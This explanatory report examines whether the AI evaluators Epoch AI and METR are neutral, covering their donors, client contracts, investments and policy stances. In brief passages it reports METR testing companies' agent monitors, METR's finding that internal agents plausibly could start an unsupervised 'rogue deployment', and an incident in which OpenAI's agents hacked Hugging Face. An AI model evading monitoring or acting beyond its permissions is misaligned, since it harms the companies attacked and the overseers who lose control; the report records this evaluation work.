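# Can Epoch AI and METR Be Neutral? Funding, AI Company Ties and the Evidence

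## What are Epoch AI and METR, and what kind of neutrality does each claim?

Epoch AI and METR are US research nonprofits that measure artificial intelligence from outside the companies that build it. Epoch collects data on how much computing power goes into each model, how large the data centers are, and how models score on tests. METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and pronounced "meter") studies what the most advanced AI systems can do on their own and how dangerous that is. Both spend most of their effort on the few companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

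Epoch AI and METR ask readers to trust them as independent. Both get much of their money from donors who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both work with the companies they measure. "Neutral" can mean several things, and the two organizations do not claim the same kinds of neutrality, so the argument over whether they are neutral is hard to follow without separating those meanings.

### Where they came from and what they do

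Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled data on machine learning models, according to *Making sense of AI* on Epoch AI's website. Their first well-known paper, published in 2022, gathered figures on training compute (the amount of calculation used to produce a model) for more than 100 systems from across the history of the field. Seven people, including its director, Jaime Sevilla, founded Epoch in April 2022. For its first years, Epoch's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research organization with close ties to the effective altruism movement. A fiscal sponsor is a nonprofit that receives a project's money and provides its legal and administrative structure. Epoch left Rethink Priorities in early 2025 to become a nonprofit with its own board, and had 21 full-time staff by the end of that year, according to its review of the year (Epoch AI, 2026).

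Epoch's data work has grown from one spreadsheet of models to public databases of AI hardware, chip clusters and data centers. Epoch tracks the data centers partly through satellite images and building permits. It later added benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Its best known is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Since October 2025 Epoch has also published the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into a single number.

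METR started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and on 4 December 2023 it took the name METR as a separate nonprofit. Both dates come from *Updates*, METR's running list of its publications.

METR's most quoted measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then give the same tasks to an AI model and find the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour. The figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model may finish in minutes. METR (2025) wrote that many readers had taken the upward trend in time horizons to apply to all tasks, when METR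 meant it to apply only to software tasks that a program can grade.

METR also works inside AI companies or closely with them. It tests some models before their release, reviews the risk reports that companies write about themselves, and tries to defeat the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for March to June, described its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing.

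Both organizations developed within two overlapping communities, effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can per dollar or hour, and they use evidence to compare causes and decide where to give. Many donors in the movement now rank catastrophic risk from AI near the top. The AI safety community is a looser network of researchers, funders and forecasters who work to prevent such catastrophes, for instance people losing control of powerful AI systems. Epoch's closest partners at its launch were Rethink Priorities and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025 and is now Epoch's largest donor. Tom Davidson advised Epoch in 2022 while working at Open Philanthropy, and he was on Epoch's board by January 2026.

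Epoch and METR are also linked to each other. Ajeya Cotra, another member of Epoch's board in January 2026, was on METR's technical staff by November, and METR paid Epoch in 2025 to develop a software engineering benchmark. Agreement between the two is therefore probably somewhat weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

### Who relies on them

People outside the AI companies have few other sources of information about AI. Sevilla argued in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (5 June 2025) that this information by default stays with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. The companies publish a good deal about their own models, but they have products to sell.

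The British government was an early user of Epoch's data. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* says that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology discussed Epoch's research in its paper *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, and that Epoch supported the department through consultations that year. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, told Epoch that he and his colleagues had used its Capabilities Index to estimate the recent pace of software progress for their next model.

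On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR had itself investigated the agents' behavior. Newspapers also use METR's work, most heavily when a result surprises them. Of the 23 press items that METR listed on its homepage in November 2026, ten dated from 10 to 21 July 2025, just after it published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

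Epoch's 2025 review also includes a testimonial from Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who wrote that Epoch is "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Epoch asked for that comment in a survey of its own audience and chose which answers to print, so it is weak evidence of how people at large see the organization, though better evidence of what Epoch wants to be trusted for.

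### Four meanings of "neutral"

An organization is independent if no funder and no company it studies can decide what it publishes. Its results are impartial if they do not favor anyone's interests or opinions. Non-advocacy means that it recommends no policy and does not lobby, and neutrality on AI progress means that it takes no position on whether faster AI development is good. An organization can have any of these without the others. For example, a lobby group may publish accurate figures, and a careful statistician may depend on a single donor for funding. Epoch claims all four in some form, while METR claims only independence and impartiality.

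Epoch AI and METR both use the word "independent", but they follow different rules. In November 2026, METR's "About" page stated that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", though it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which companies measure use of their models). METR does not accept donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments. On its donation page, METR credits a wide range of independent donors with making its evaluations "independent and trustworthy".

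Epoch takes paid work from AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so its claim to neutrality has to rest on who controls the output. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a page that lists its donors and clients, also gives the questions Epoch asks itself before it accepts a partner. By November 2026 one of them was whether Epoch would have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". Sevilla's post of June 2025 contains a nearly identical list without that question, so Epoch seems to have written the condition down between those dates. The condition covers only "publishable" outputs, so it does not apply to the private reports that some clients get, although Epoch says it prefers projects that end in something public.

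In the same post, Sevilla wrote that Epoch was considering whether to test companies' models before release, and that he worried about confidentiality agreements that would stop it from sharing what it learned. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its first work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude entirely under such agreements, had no right to disclose findings outside the companies, and should not be considered to have "audited" either model. METR was financially independent in that period but had little independence over what it published, though the terms have since changed.

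Epoch AI and METR sound most alike when they claim to be impartial. Under the heading "Stay impartial", Epoch AI writes, "We study facts without an agenda." METR says it is "our highest priority that our assessments of companies are accurate and impartial", and promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant reports. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives someone a reason to prefer one finding over another, whether or not it changes the finding. METR's claim is narrower because it covers only assessments of companies, which leaves the organization free to have an outlook.

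In its August 2025 notes on communication, METR said that many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry "that humanity is unprepared to safely handle highly capable AI systems". The notes are mostly about how to handle results that conflict with such a belief. For the main graph from its trial with programmers, the staff considered two headlines. One was that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, which had stronger statistical support and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. The other was that AI slowed these developers down. The researchers suspected that the slowdown might not carry over to other kinds of work or to later models, and they were tempted to play it down. They put it in the title anyway, with as much context as would fit, partly because playing it down would have misled people if the researchers were wrong about AI in general.

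This is a reasonable account of how people with strong views can still report fairly. But it is METR's own account of a single case, and an easier one, because the awkward finding was impossible to miss. It is less reassuring about findings that agree with what the staff already believe, since nobody has the same reason to argue about the title.

Epoch AI and METR differ on policy. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI's *For press* page described Epoch as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit". On its funding page, Epoch answers "No" to the question of whether it lobbies or advocates for specific policies. It does point out what a policy would do. For example, if a rule applied to every developer whose models exceed some amount of training compute, Epoch might estimate how many developers the rule would cover and add that the threshold must rise if the rule is to stay narrow. It is debatable whether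 this counts as advice, because it in effect tells a legislator who wants a narrow rule what to do, but is equally useful to one who wants a broad rule.

METR makes no comparable promise. It employs policy staff and has answered several US government requests for comment. The closest it comes is writing that there may be a place for "advocacy-shaped" communication, but that it generally puts accuracy, integrity and rigor first, even when that reduces its influence. Someone with inside knowledge of METR has summarized its strategy as being boring, neutral and straightforward, and explaining rather than persuading. The same summary includes acting as a counterbalance to the AI companies, which is not really a disinterested role.

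The widest gap concerns AI progress itself. In 2025 Epoch AI said its staff were split on whether advancing AI would ultimately benefit society, and that as an organization it was "decidedly neutral on this question". It said it would continue projects that advance AI or slow it down, as long as their main purpose was public understanding. The November 2026 version of the funding page keeps the phrase. This is an unusual position for a group with Epoch's origins. A member of Epoch's management, who warned that colleagues might not endorse the explanation, has said Epoch chooses not to discuss AI risk in public because its people disagree about the risk, talk of it would put off readers who doubt it, and the evidence falls short of what Epoch is comfortable writing about. Any careful researcher might give the first and third reasons, but the second is about keeping an audience, so Epoch's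 silence on risk should not be read as a finding that the risk is small.

METR could not say the same without giving up its purpose, which it describes as publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It says it studies whether AI developers "are on track to lose control" of their most advanced agents. It grants that such systems could do enormous good as well as enormous harm, and it does not say that AI development should be slower. But it openly cares about the outcome. A fire inspector also wants to prevent fires, and people accept the inspector's reports because others can check the wiring. It is less clear how far others can check METR's findings, because much of its evidence comes from models and documents that only the companies hold.

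None of the four meanings of neutrality covers the choice of what to measure. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, criticizes long-term risk arguments for an "illusion of neutrality". It argues that a focus on human extinction looks apolitical because everybody agrees extinction would be bad, but that this focus draws attention toward imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers and away from present harms that are harder to count. The objection applies more to METR than to Epoch, because METR studies catastrophic risk, while Epoch's databases cover things like electricity demand and chip sales, which interest people of every opinion. Neither organization claims to choose its questions neutrally, and Epoch says it has "an opinionated view on what questions are most important to work on".

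### How the claims changed

Epoch's founders did not describe it as neutral when they announced it to the effective altruism community in 2022. They said it would support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They wrote that knowing when and how such systems would arrive was central to the strategy decisions of grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. A fundraising appeal, written when Epoch had 13 people, added that Epoch wanted to enable better governance of the transition to transformative AI and to study which levers could influence AI progress, which suggests it expected others to act on its research.

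In the discussion of that first announcement, a reader worried that publicizing the gains from ever larger models could feed the race to build them. Someone on the team replied that Epoch had at least three times dropped a project or edited information out of an article, for reasons such as not wanting to call attention to the topic. The team member also argued that AI safety people had become too guarded and that more openness would do good. So in its early days Epoch sometimes considered how publishing might affect the pace of AI, which an organization neutral on AI progress would presumably not do.

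In the opening lines of its impact report for 2023, Epoch AI no longer mentioned the strategic purpose and called itself "a multidisciplinary research institute investigating the trajectory of Artificial Intelligence". It also planned to find one or two more funders to "solidify the independence and continuity of the organization", in effect admitting that relying on a single grantmaker was a weakness. The word "neutral" appears in neither that report nor the 2022 announcement.

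Epoch's claim of neutrality dates from Sevilla's post of June 2025. The post discusses two earlier episodes that had damaged goodwill toward Epoch: the late disclosure of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, and the departure of several staff members to found Mechanize, a company that aims to help automate work. Some people in the AI safety community had assumed that Epoch existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and were surprised to learn otherwise. The wording has since become stricter. In 2025 Epoch said it would not "outright make official policy recommendations", and encouraged its staff to offer personal opinions. The November 2026 version states that Epoch "does not make policy recommendations" and does not lobby. It still mentions the staff's diverse opinions but no longer says that Epoch encourages them to share those opinions. In September 2026 Epoch described its purpose from the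 start as helping people understand AI "from a neutral perspective", and said its founders wanted more rigor in place of hype.

That history is incomplete. The founders did want rigor, and the 2022 announcement includes many plans for data and quantitative models. But they wanted it for a particular set of decision-makers with a particular worry, which the later account omits. Growth may explain the change, since an organization that serves energy researchers, investors and several governments has reason to drop the vocabulary of one movement. Epoch may also have adopted neutrality as a label once its old associations had become awkward on both sides. The dates fit either explanation, and both could be true.

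METR's wording has changed much less than Epoch's. Its early homepage, which still had the notice of the December 2023 separation at the top, said that METR "works on assessing whether cutting-edge AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to society". Another early version, preserved in EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*, gave the aim as informing humanity before it develops transformative AI, the concept that Epoch started from and later set aside. In November 2026 the homepage had a plainer line about informing the public of "the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems". The intended audience is now wider and the tone cooler, but risks are still mentioned first.

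## Who funds Epoch AI and METR?

Epoch AI and METR both get most of their funding from donations. Epoch depends heavily on one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, and also earns money from clients, including some AI companies whose models it scores. METR has a longer list of donors and earns nothing from AI companies. Epoch's funding is easier to check because it publishes the date and amount of most large gifts, while METR publishes very few amounts.

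### Epoch's donors

Coefficient Giving mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made nine grants to Epoch between June 2022 and October 2026, according to Epoch AI's funding page as of 17 November 2026.

| Date | Coefficient Giving grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
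| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

Epoch lists other donations of $70,000 or more.

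| Date | Other donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Carl Shulman | $100,000 | General support |
| September 2024 | Sentinel Bio | $80,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| January 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
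| September 2025 | Sentinel Bio | $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| December 2025 | Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Not published | Pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems |
| May 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $195,000 | General support |
| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $451,000 | General support |
| **Total of published amounts** | | **$2,211,000** | |

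Coefficient Giving therefore supplied about 96% of the donations listed with an amount. Its share of Epoch's total income must be lower, because the tables omit client payments, which Epoch does not disclose, as well as small gifts and whatever Schmidt Sciences gave. Epoch also does not publish how many years each grant covers. The $22.7 million from October 2026 may have to last several years, so it is not a guide to Epoch's annual budget.

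Coefficient Giving would probably still account for most of Epoch's funding if the missing income were counted. Clients and small donors would have had to pay Epoch about $46 million since 2022 to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half, which is implausible for such a small organization.

Epoch has also become more dependent on Coefficient Giving, despite its earlier plan to find more funders. An older version of its funding page, *Our Funding*, includes the gifts of January 2025 but not the grant of that April, so it dates from early 2025. Coefficient Giving had supplied about 91% of the donations itemized there. In 2025, the year Epoch's funding was most varied, about 14% of the listed money came from others. In 2026 the others gave $646,000, or about 2%, while Coefficient Giving gave $26.1 million. Epoch did find new funders, but their gifts did not keep pace with the increase in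 Coefficient Giving's support.

The smaller donors are also more closely connected than the table suggests. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he is the main source of more than half of the $2.2 million. Shulman is a researcher who has long worked with effective altruist organizations, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment fund focused on AI.

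### Epoch's clients

Epoch names the organizations it has worked with but doesn't disclose how much they paid, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It calls the list "collaborations and consultations", so some of the joint reports may have involved no fee.

| Type | Organization | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024/25); a data audit of FrontierMath and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems (2026) |
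| | Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| | xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| | Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Other AI business | Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
| Governments | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024/25) |
| | Advanced Research + Invention Agency (UK) | Analysis of generations of AI chips (2025) |
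| | EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| Investors | Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs | Consultations (2025/26) |
| | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in reinforcement learning (2025) |
| Others | EPRI, an electricity research institute | Joint report on energy demand (2024/25) |
| | AI Index | Joint report on development costs and an investigation of AI applications (2024/25) |
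| | METR | Building a software engineering benchmark (2025) |

The distinction between donors and clients is sometimes unclear. Epoch listed Sentinel Bio as a collaborator in early 2025 but as a donor by November 2026, for the same project on biological AI models.

Epoch aims to charge prices "at least on par with industry consultants" so that it does not accidentally subsidize its partners. This is a sensible policy, because if Epoch worked for OpenAI at a discount, its charitable donors would in effect be paying for part of OpenAI's research. But contracts at market rates can be profitable, and Epoch puts any profit back into its mission, mainly into its public research. Some of that free work then depends on clients coming back. OpenAI returned for two more projects in 2026, and Google DeepMind appears three times in the list. Epoch therefore has something to lose if it publishes a result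 that embarrasses either company. This incentive is not evidence that Epoch has ever acted on it.

Other clients create different incentives. Investors pay to learn where AI is heading before their competitors do, which gives Epoch a reason to keep some of its better findings private or release them late. Epoch says private work, such as consulting for governments on sensitive topics, is the exception. The EU AI Office oversees rules that depend partly on how much compute was used to train a model, which is the quantity Epoch is best known for estimating. A regulator that pays for advice may prefer an adviser who finds its thresholds workable, although a wrong estimate would also embarrass the regulator.

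All these clients pay because AI seems to be changing quickly, and fewer of them would need Epoch if progress visibly stalled. That probably gives Epoch a mild reason to prefer results that make AI look important and fast-moving.

Epoch's investments create the same incentive more directly. It puts part of its funds into "semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio", and says any gains would increase its capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most". This hedge makes financial sense because, if AI advances quickly, Epoch's research becomes more urgent and more expensive, and the shares should rise at about the same time. But it works only because Epoch becomes richer when investors believe that AI is advancing, and Epoch publishes data that investors read.

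Epoch publishes neither the size of the holdings nor the names of the companies, so it is difficult to judge how serious this is. A small holding would hardly matter, because an ordinary index fund already contains a good deal of chip and technology stock. A deliberate bet well above the market's weighting would matter more, and Epoch's explanation suggests at least some deliberate choice. In early 2025 Epoch mentioned these stocks under the heading "Conflict of Interest", next to its contracts with AI companies. The current page covers them under the question "Do you invest in AI?".

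Epoch's page also contains no rule about trading. Coefficient Giving forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list or on important nonpublic information. Epoch may have a similar internal rule. It would need one because it has evaluated models for Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, sets a standard for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. Under it, these evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the companies. If Epoch's contracts with OpenAI and Google DeepMind count as significant, it could not take that role at either company. Epoch mostly works from outside and does not claim the role, so the rule restricts what it could do in future more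 than it counts against its current work. METR does claim the role, and its funding has stayed within this particular rule.

### METR's donors

METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) reported that the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the nonprofit TED, had raised about $38 million for Canary. Canary is a joint project in which METR and the research institute RAND develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months.

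| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The Audacious Project | About $17 million, METR's part of about $38 million |
| Six months to August 2026 | Donors not itemized | About $71 million in commitments |
| In place by November 2026 | European AI Office, technical assistance contract | "A small part" of METR's income |

The $71 million committed to METR is more than all the donations Epoch has itemized since 2022. Commitments are promises to pay, possibly over several years, so the figure does not show what METR received or spent in that period. Some press coverage doubled it to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million, which assumes that donors will keep making new commitments at the same rate.

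By November 2026 METR named the following supporters, almost all of them without amounts:

- The Audacious Project, and the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine money from many givers.
- The Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and Expa.org.
- Donors who follow recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
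- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests AI models.
- Individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field and Steve Newman.

METR's funders are a wider group than Epoch's. Longview, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have close links to effective altruism, but Pew and Packard are large general foundations. The Audacious Project's funders include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, none of which focuses mainly on AI. One reader of a METR fundraising post argued that individual effective altruists should probably give elsewhere, because METR could now raise money outside the movement.

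Nobody outside METR can tell how concentrated its funding is, because METR doesn't publish the amount from each donor. The seventeen donors it lists may have promised similar amounts, or one may have promised most of the $71 million. METR's claim to broad support is plausible, but readers can see that Epoch depends on one donor only because Epoch publishes the amounts. If METR did the same, readers could compare the two properly.

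METR seems to need any particular donor less than it used to. In 2025 it wrote that fundraising partly constrained its recruiting because it had to compete with rising pay at AI companies. By September 2026 its chief executive, Beth Barnes, was telling reporters that METR struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An organization that lacks people more than money can risk annoying a donor, at least for a while.

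### Did Coefficient Giving fund METR?

Coefficient Giving funded METR's parent, the Alignment Research Center. In 2022, under its old name, it recommended grants totaling $1,515,000 for the center. Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the center's evaluation work that year, and some of the money may well have paid for it.

The published record does not show a direct grant to METR since it became a separate organization. METR names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, as a donor. But some of the couple's money could still have reached METR, because its list of supporters ends with "many others" and a pooled fund can pass on money without revealing whose it was.

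The question became prominent in September 2026, when the writer Kevin Bass posted a long accusation on X that drew nearly 5 million views. Bass claimed that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that these support METR, and that METR then writes favorable safety reviews of Anthropic. The news site Protos summarized the post in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but said it had not checked whether the claims were true. The only Coefficient Giving grants Protos cited were two awards, worth $3.7 million, to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

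The accusation is therefore weakest on the link between Coefficient Giving and METR. The funding part of Bass's argument fits Epoch much better, since Epoch discloses that nearly all its itemized donations come from Coefficient Giving. Epoch scores Anthropic's models against competitors' models, though it does not review Anthropic's safety.

### METR's rule on gifts from AI company employees

In its 2025 fundraising post, METR told effective altruists that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One example it gave was that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than 50% of its funding. METR now rules out these donations.

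That limit was loose enough that employees of the companies under study could in principle have supplied almost half of METR's budget. Many of them own shares in their employer, so a good safety review could raise both their wealth and the amount they can give away. An evaluator that relied on such gifts would have a stake in the company's success even if no donor ever mentioned a review.

METR now bars such gifts completely, according to its donation page, *Why donate?*. The 2025 post has no exact date, but a reader's reply to it said the Audacious award of October 2024 had come "last year". The bar was in place by September 2026, so METR changed its policy between the post and that date. In the same period, METR began publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the first in October 2025. METR may have changed the policy because gifts from Anthropic's staff would have been hard to defend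 alongside that work, but this is only a guess. METR's list of supporters does not give their employers, so it does not show how much, if anything, such employees gave before the change.

Transluce, another nonprofit that tests AI systems, accepts gifts from AI company employees and publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. METR's earlier limit would have allowed this 38% total. METR has done more than Transluce to avoid this conflict of interest, though it is less open about it.

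METR's donation page rules out gifts from employees of AI companies but not from investors, who can have a larger interest in those companies. Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, can support METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, even though an Anthropic engineer cannot give it $1,000.

### The donors' own ties to AI companies

Several of the main donors were early investors in Anthropic. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, naming Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as participants. Tallinn has since given directly to Epoch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy, have backed both Epoch and METR.

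The value of Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake is uncertain. According to *Forbes* reports cited by Protos, the couple moved their shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and the holding was worth about $500 million by that November. *Forbes* later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. Good Ventures reported total assets of $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing, which does not name Anthropic.

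Moskovitz replied that the shares "are entirely in our foundation" and bring "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, added that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. These replies address the charge of private enrichment but not the position of the grantees. If Anthropic's value rises, the couple's philanthropy has more to give away, and an organization that depends on Coefficient Giving can expect some of the benefit. The size of Epoch's future grants may therefore depend partly on the value of a company whose models it compares with others. The link is indirect, and a foundation with $10 billion could presumably support Epoch without any Anthropic shares.

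Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its co-chief executive in 2022, when it made its first grant to Epoch and funded METR's parent. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose brother Dario is the company's chief executive. Karnofsky has said publicly that through his wife he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, where she used to work. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

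When Karnofsky moved to a new role without authority over grants, he wrote that he could not claim impartiality while married to the president of an AI company, and that selling her shares would not solve the problem. He also said in his defense that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his, and that he believes almost all the policies he supports would either lower the value of the family's shares or not affect it. Bass, by contrast, argues that alarming stories about AI help to push up Anthropic's price. Fear of AI could both help and hurt Anthropic's business, since stories of dangerous models advertise how capable the models are and also make regulation more likely. A favorable safety review of Anthropic, however, would clearly help the company.

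Coefficient Giving manages such ties mainly through disclosure. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to list relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can be telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the person off the grant. The policy is sensible, but it defines a conflict as one between a person's private interests and their duties, so it doesn't cover shares that belong to a foundation.

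The evaluators' own standard seems to have a similar gap. Joe Bak-Coleman, who criticizes how the AI Evaluator Forum's members are funded, argues that its independence standard lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical father who invests in an AI company that his two children founded. One of them leaves to start an evaluation organization, and the father's charity funds it. Readers of an evaluation would want to know about this conflict, but according to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the standard's checklist would reveal it. The standard does contain a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which an honest evaluator could read as covering this case.

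### How a donor can influence a grantee without giving orders

Epoch responds to worries about its funding mainly by pointing to the editorial independence it seeks in every partnership. It also promises to disclose any research sponsorship and any agreement with industry over access to data. These commitments would stop a donor from blocking an article or changing a number, but a dominant donor can affect an organization without asking for a change.

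The most obvious way funding could influence Epoch is through renewal. Coefficient Giving has made at least one grant to Epoch every year since 2022, and staff know that their jobs depend on the next one. They may avoid a topic because they think the donor would dislike it, even if the donor would not mind. This is less likely because about $44.4 million of the $47.8 million was general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit. If the October 2026 grant does cover several years, Epoch also has some time before it must ask again, but it will then have a larger budget that no other known donor could cover.

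The remaining $3.4 million was for specific projects: the data center tracker, a computing budget and improvements to FrontierMath. Grants like these can affect which research gets done without making the results less accurate. The data center tracker may be useful to people worried about AI catastrophe or electricity bills, but a donor with other concerns might have paid for research on, say, wages or schools. Schmidt Sciences and Sentinel Bio also funded specific projects, so Coefficient Giving is not the only funder that can have this kind of influence.

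The shared social circle is the hardest of these influences to measure. Coefficient Giving writes that many of its staff are active in, or have close personal ties to, communities that benefit from its grants. Its policy discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees, but people move between the organizations. Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who sit on Epoch's board, both used to work at Open Philanthropy, for example. Such people understand the research and can criticize it in detail, but they are also likely to share the donor's sense of which questions are interesting and which claims need little proof.

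METR has similar personal ties to AI companies, although its money comes from more places. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR with candor but argues that it would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors, who generally count as conflicted if they have dated or lived with the people they audit. This standard is demanding for a small field, where most people qualified to test advanced AI have worked with or near the companies, but readers may have it in mind when they see the word "independent".

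METR, its donors and other AI evaluators have some people in common. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding advisor at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another evaluator called Guidelight, used to be a policy advisor at OpenAI and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. None of these ties is improper, but together they make it less likely that a METR employee, a donor and a rival evaluator would start from very different assumptions about AI.

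Sixteen months after Epoch declared itself neutral on AI progress, Coefficient Giving, which prioritizes catastrophic risk from AI, made its largest grant to Epoch so far. The grant is evidence against the idea that Coefficient Giving punishes disagreement. Coefficient Giving may respect Epoch's independence. It may also think a neutral source of data persuades governments better than another organization that warns about AI, in which case it would be paying partly for Epoch's neutrality.

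## How far do they keep out of policy advocacy?

Governments have more reason to trust data from an organization that isn't also asking them for something. Epoch AI says it makes no policy recommendations, and its published work mostly fits that description. METR makes no such claim, and has sent advice to US government agencies since 2023.

Much of both organizations' work falls somewhere between publishing a number and calling for a law. The table below runs from the least advocacy to the most, with invented examples.

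| Step | What the organization does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting data | Publishes a measurement or estimate | "Eight developers have trained a model this large." |
| Stating consequences | Describes what a policy would do | "This law would cover eight developers now and twenty in two years." |
| Recommending a practice | Tells companies what they should do | "Developers should publish their safety tests." |
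| Recommending a rule | Tells a government what it should require | "The law should make developers publish their safety tests." |

Epoch also says it does not lobby, but that is a narrower promise. Under US tax law, only attempts to influence legislation count as lobbying, so a nonprofit can ask a federal agency for a strict new regulation and truthfully say it doesn't lobby.

### Epoch's compute threshold

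Epoch AI's own example of informing a debate without taking a side is estimating how many developers a compute threshold would cover. Epoch would look up the training compute of each known model, count the developers with at least one model above the threshold, and project that count forward. The projection matters because developers use more compute each year, so a threshold that covers a few companies today will cover more later.

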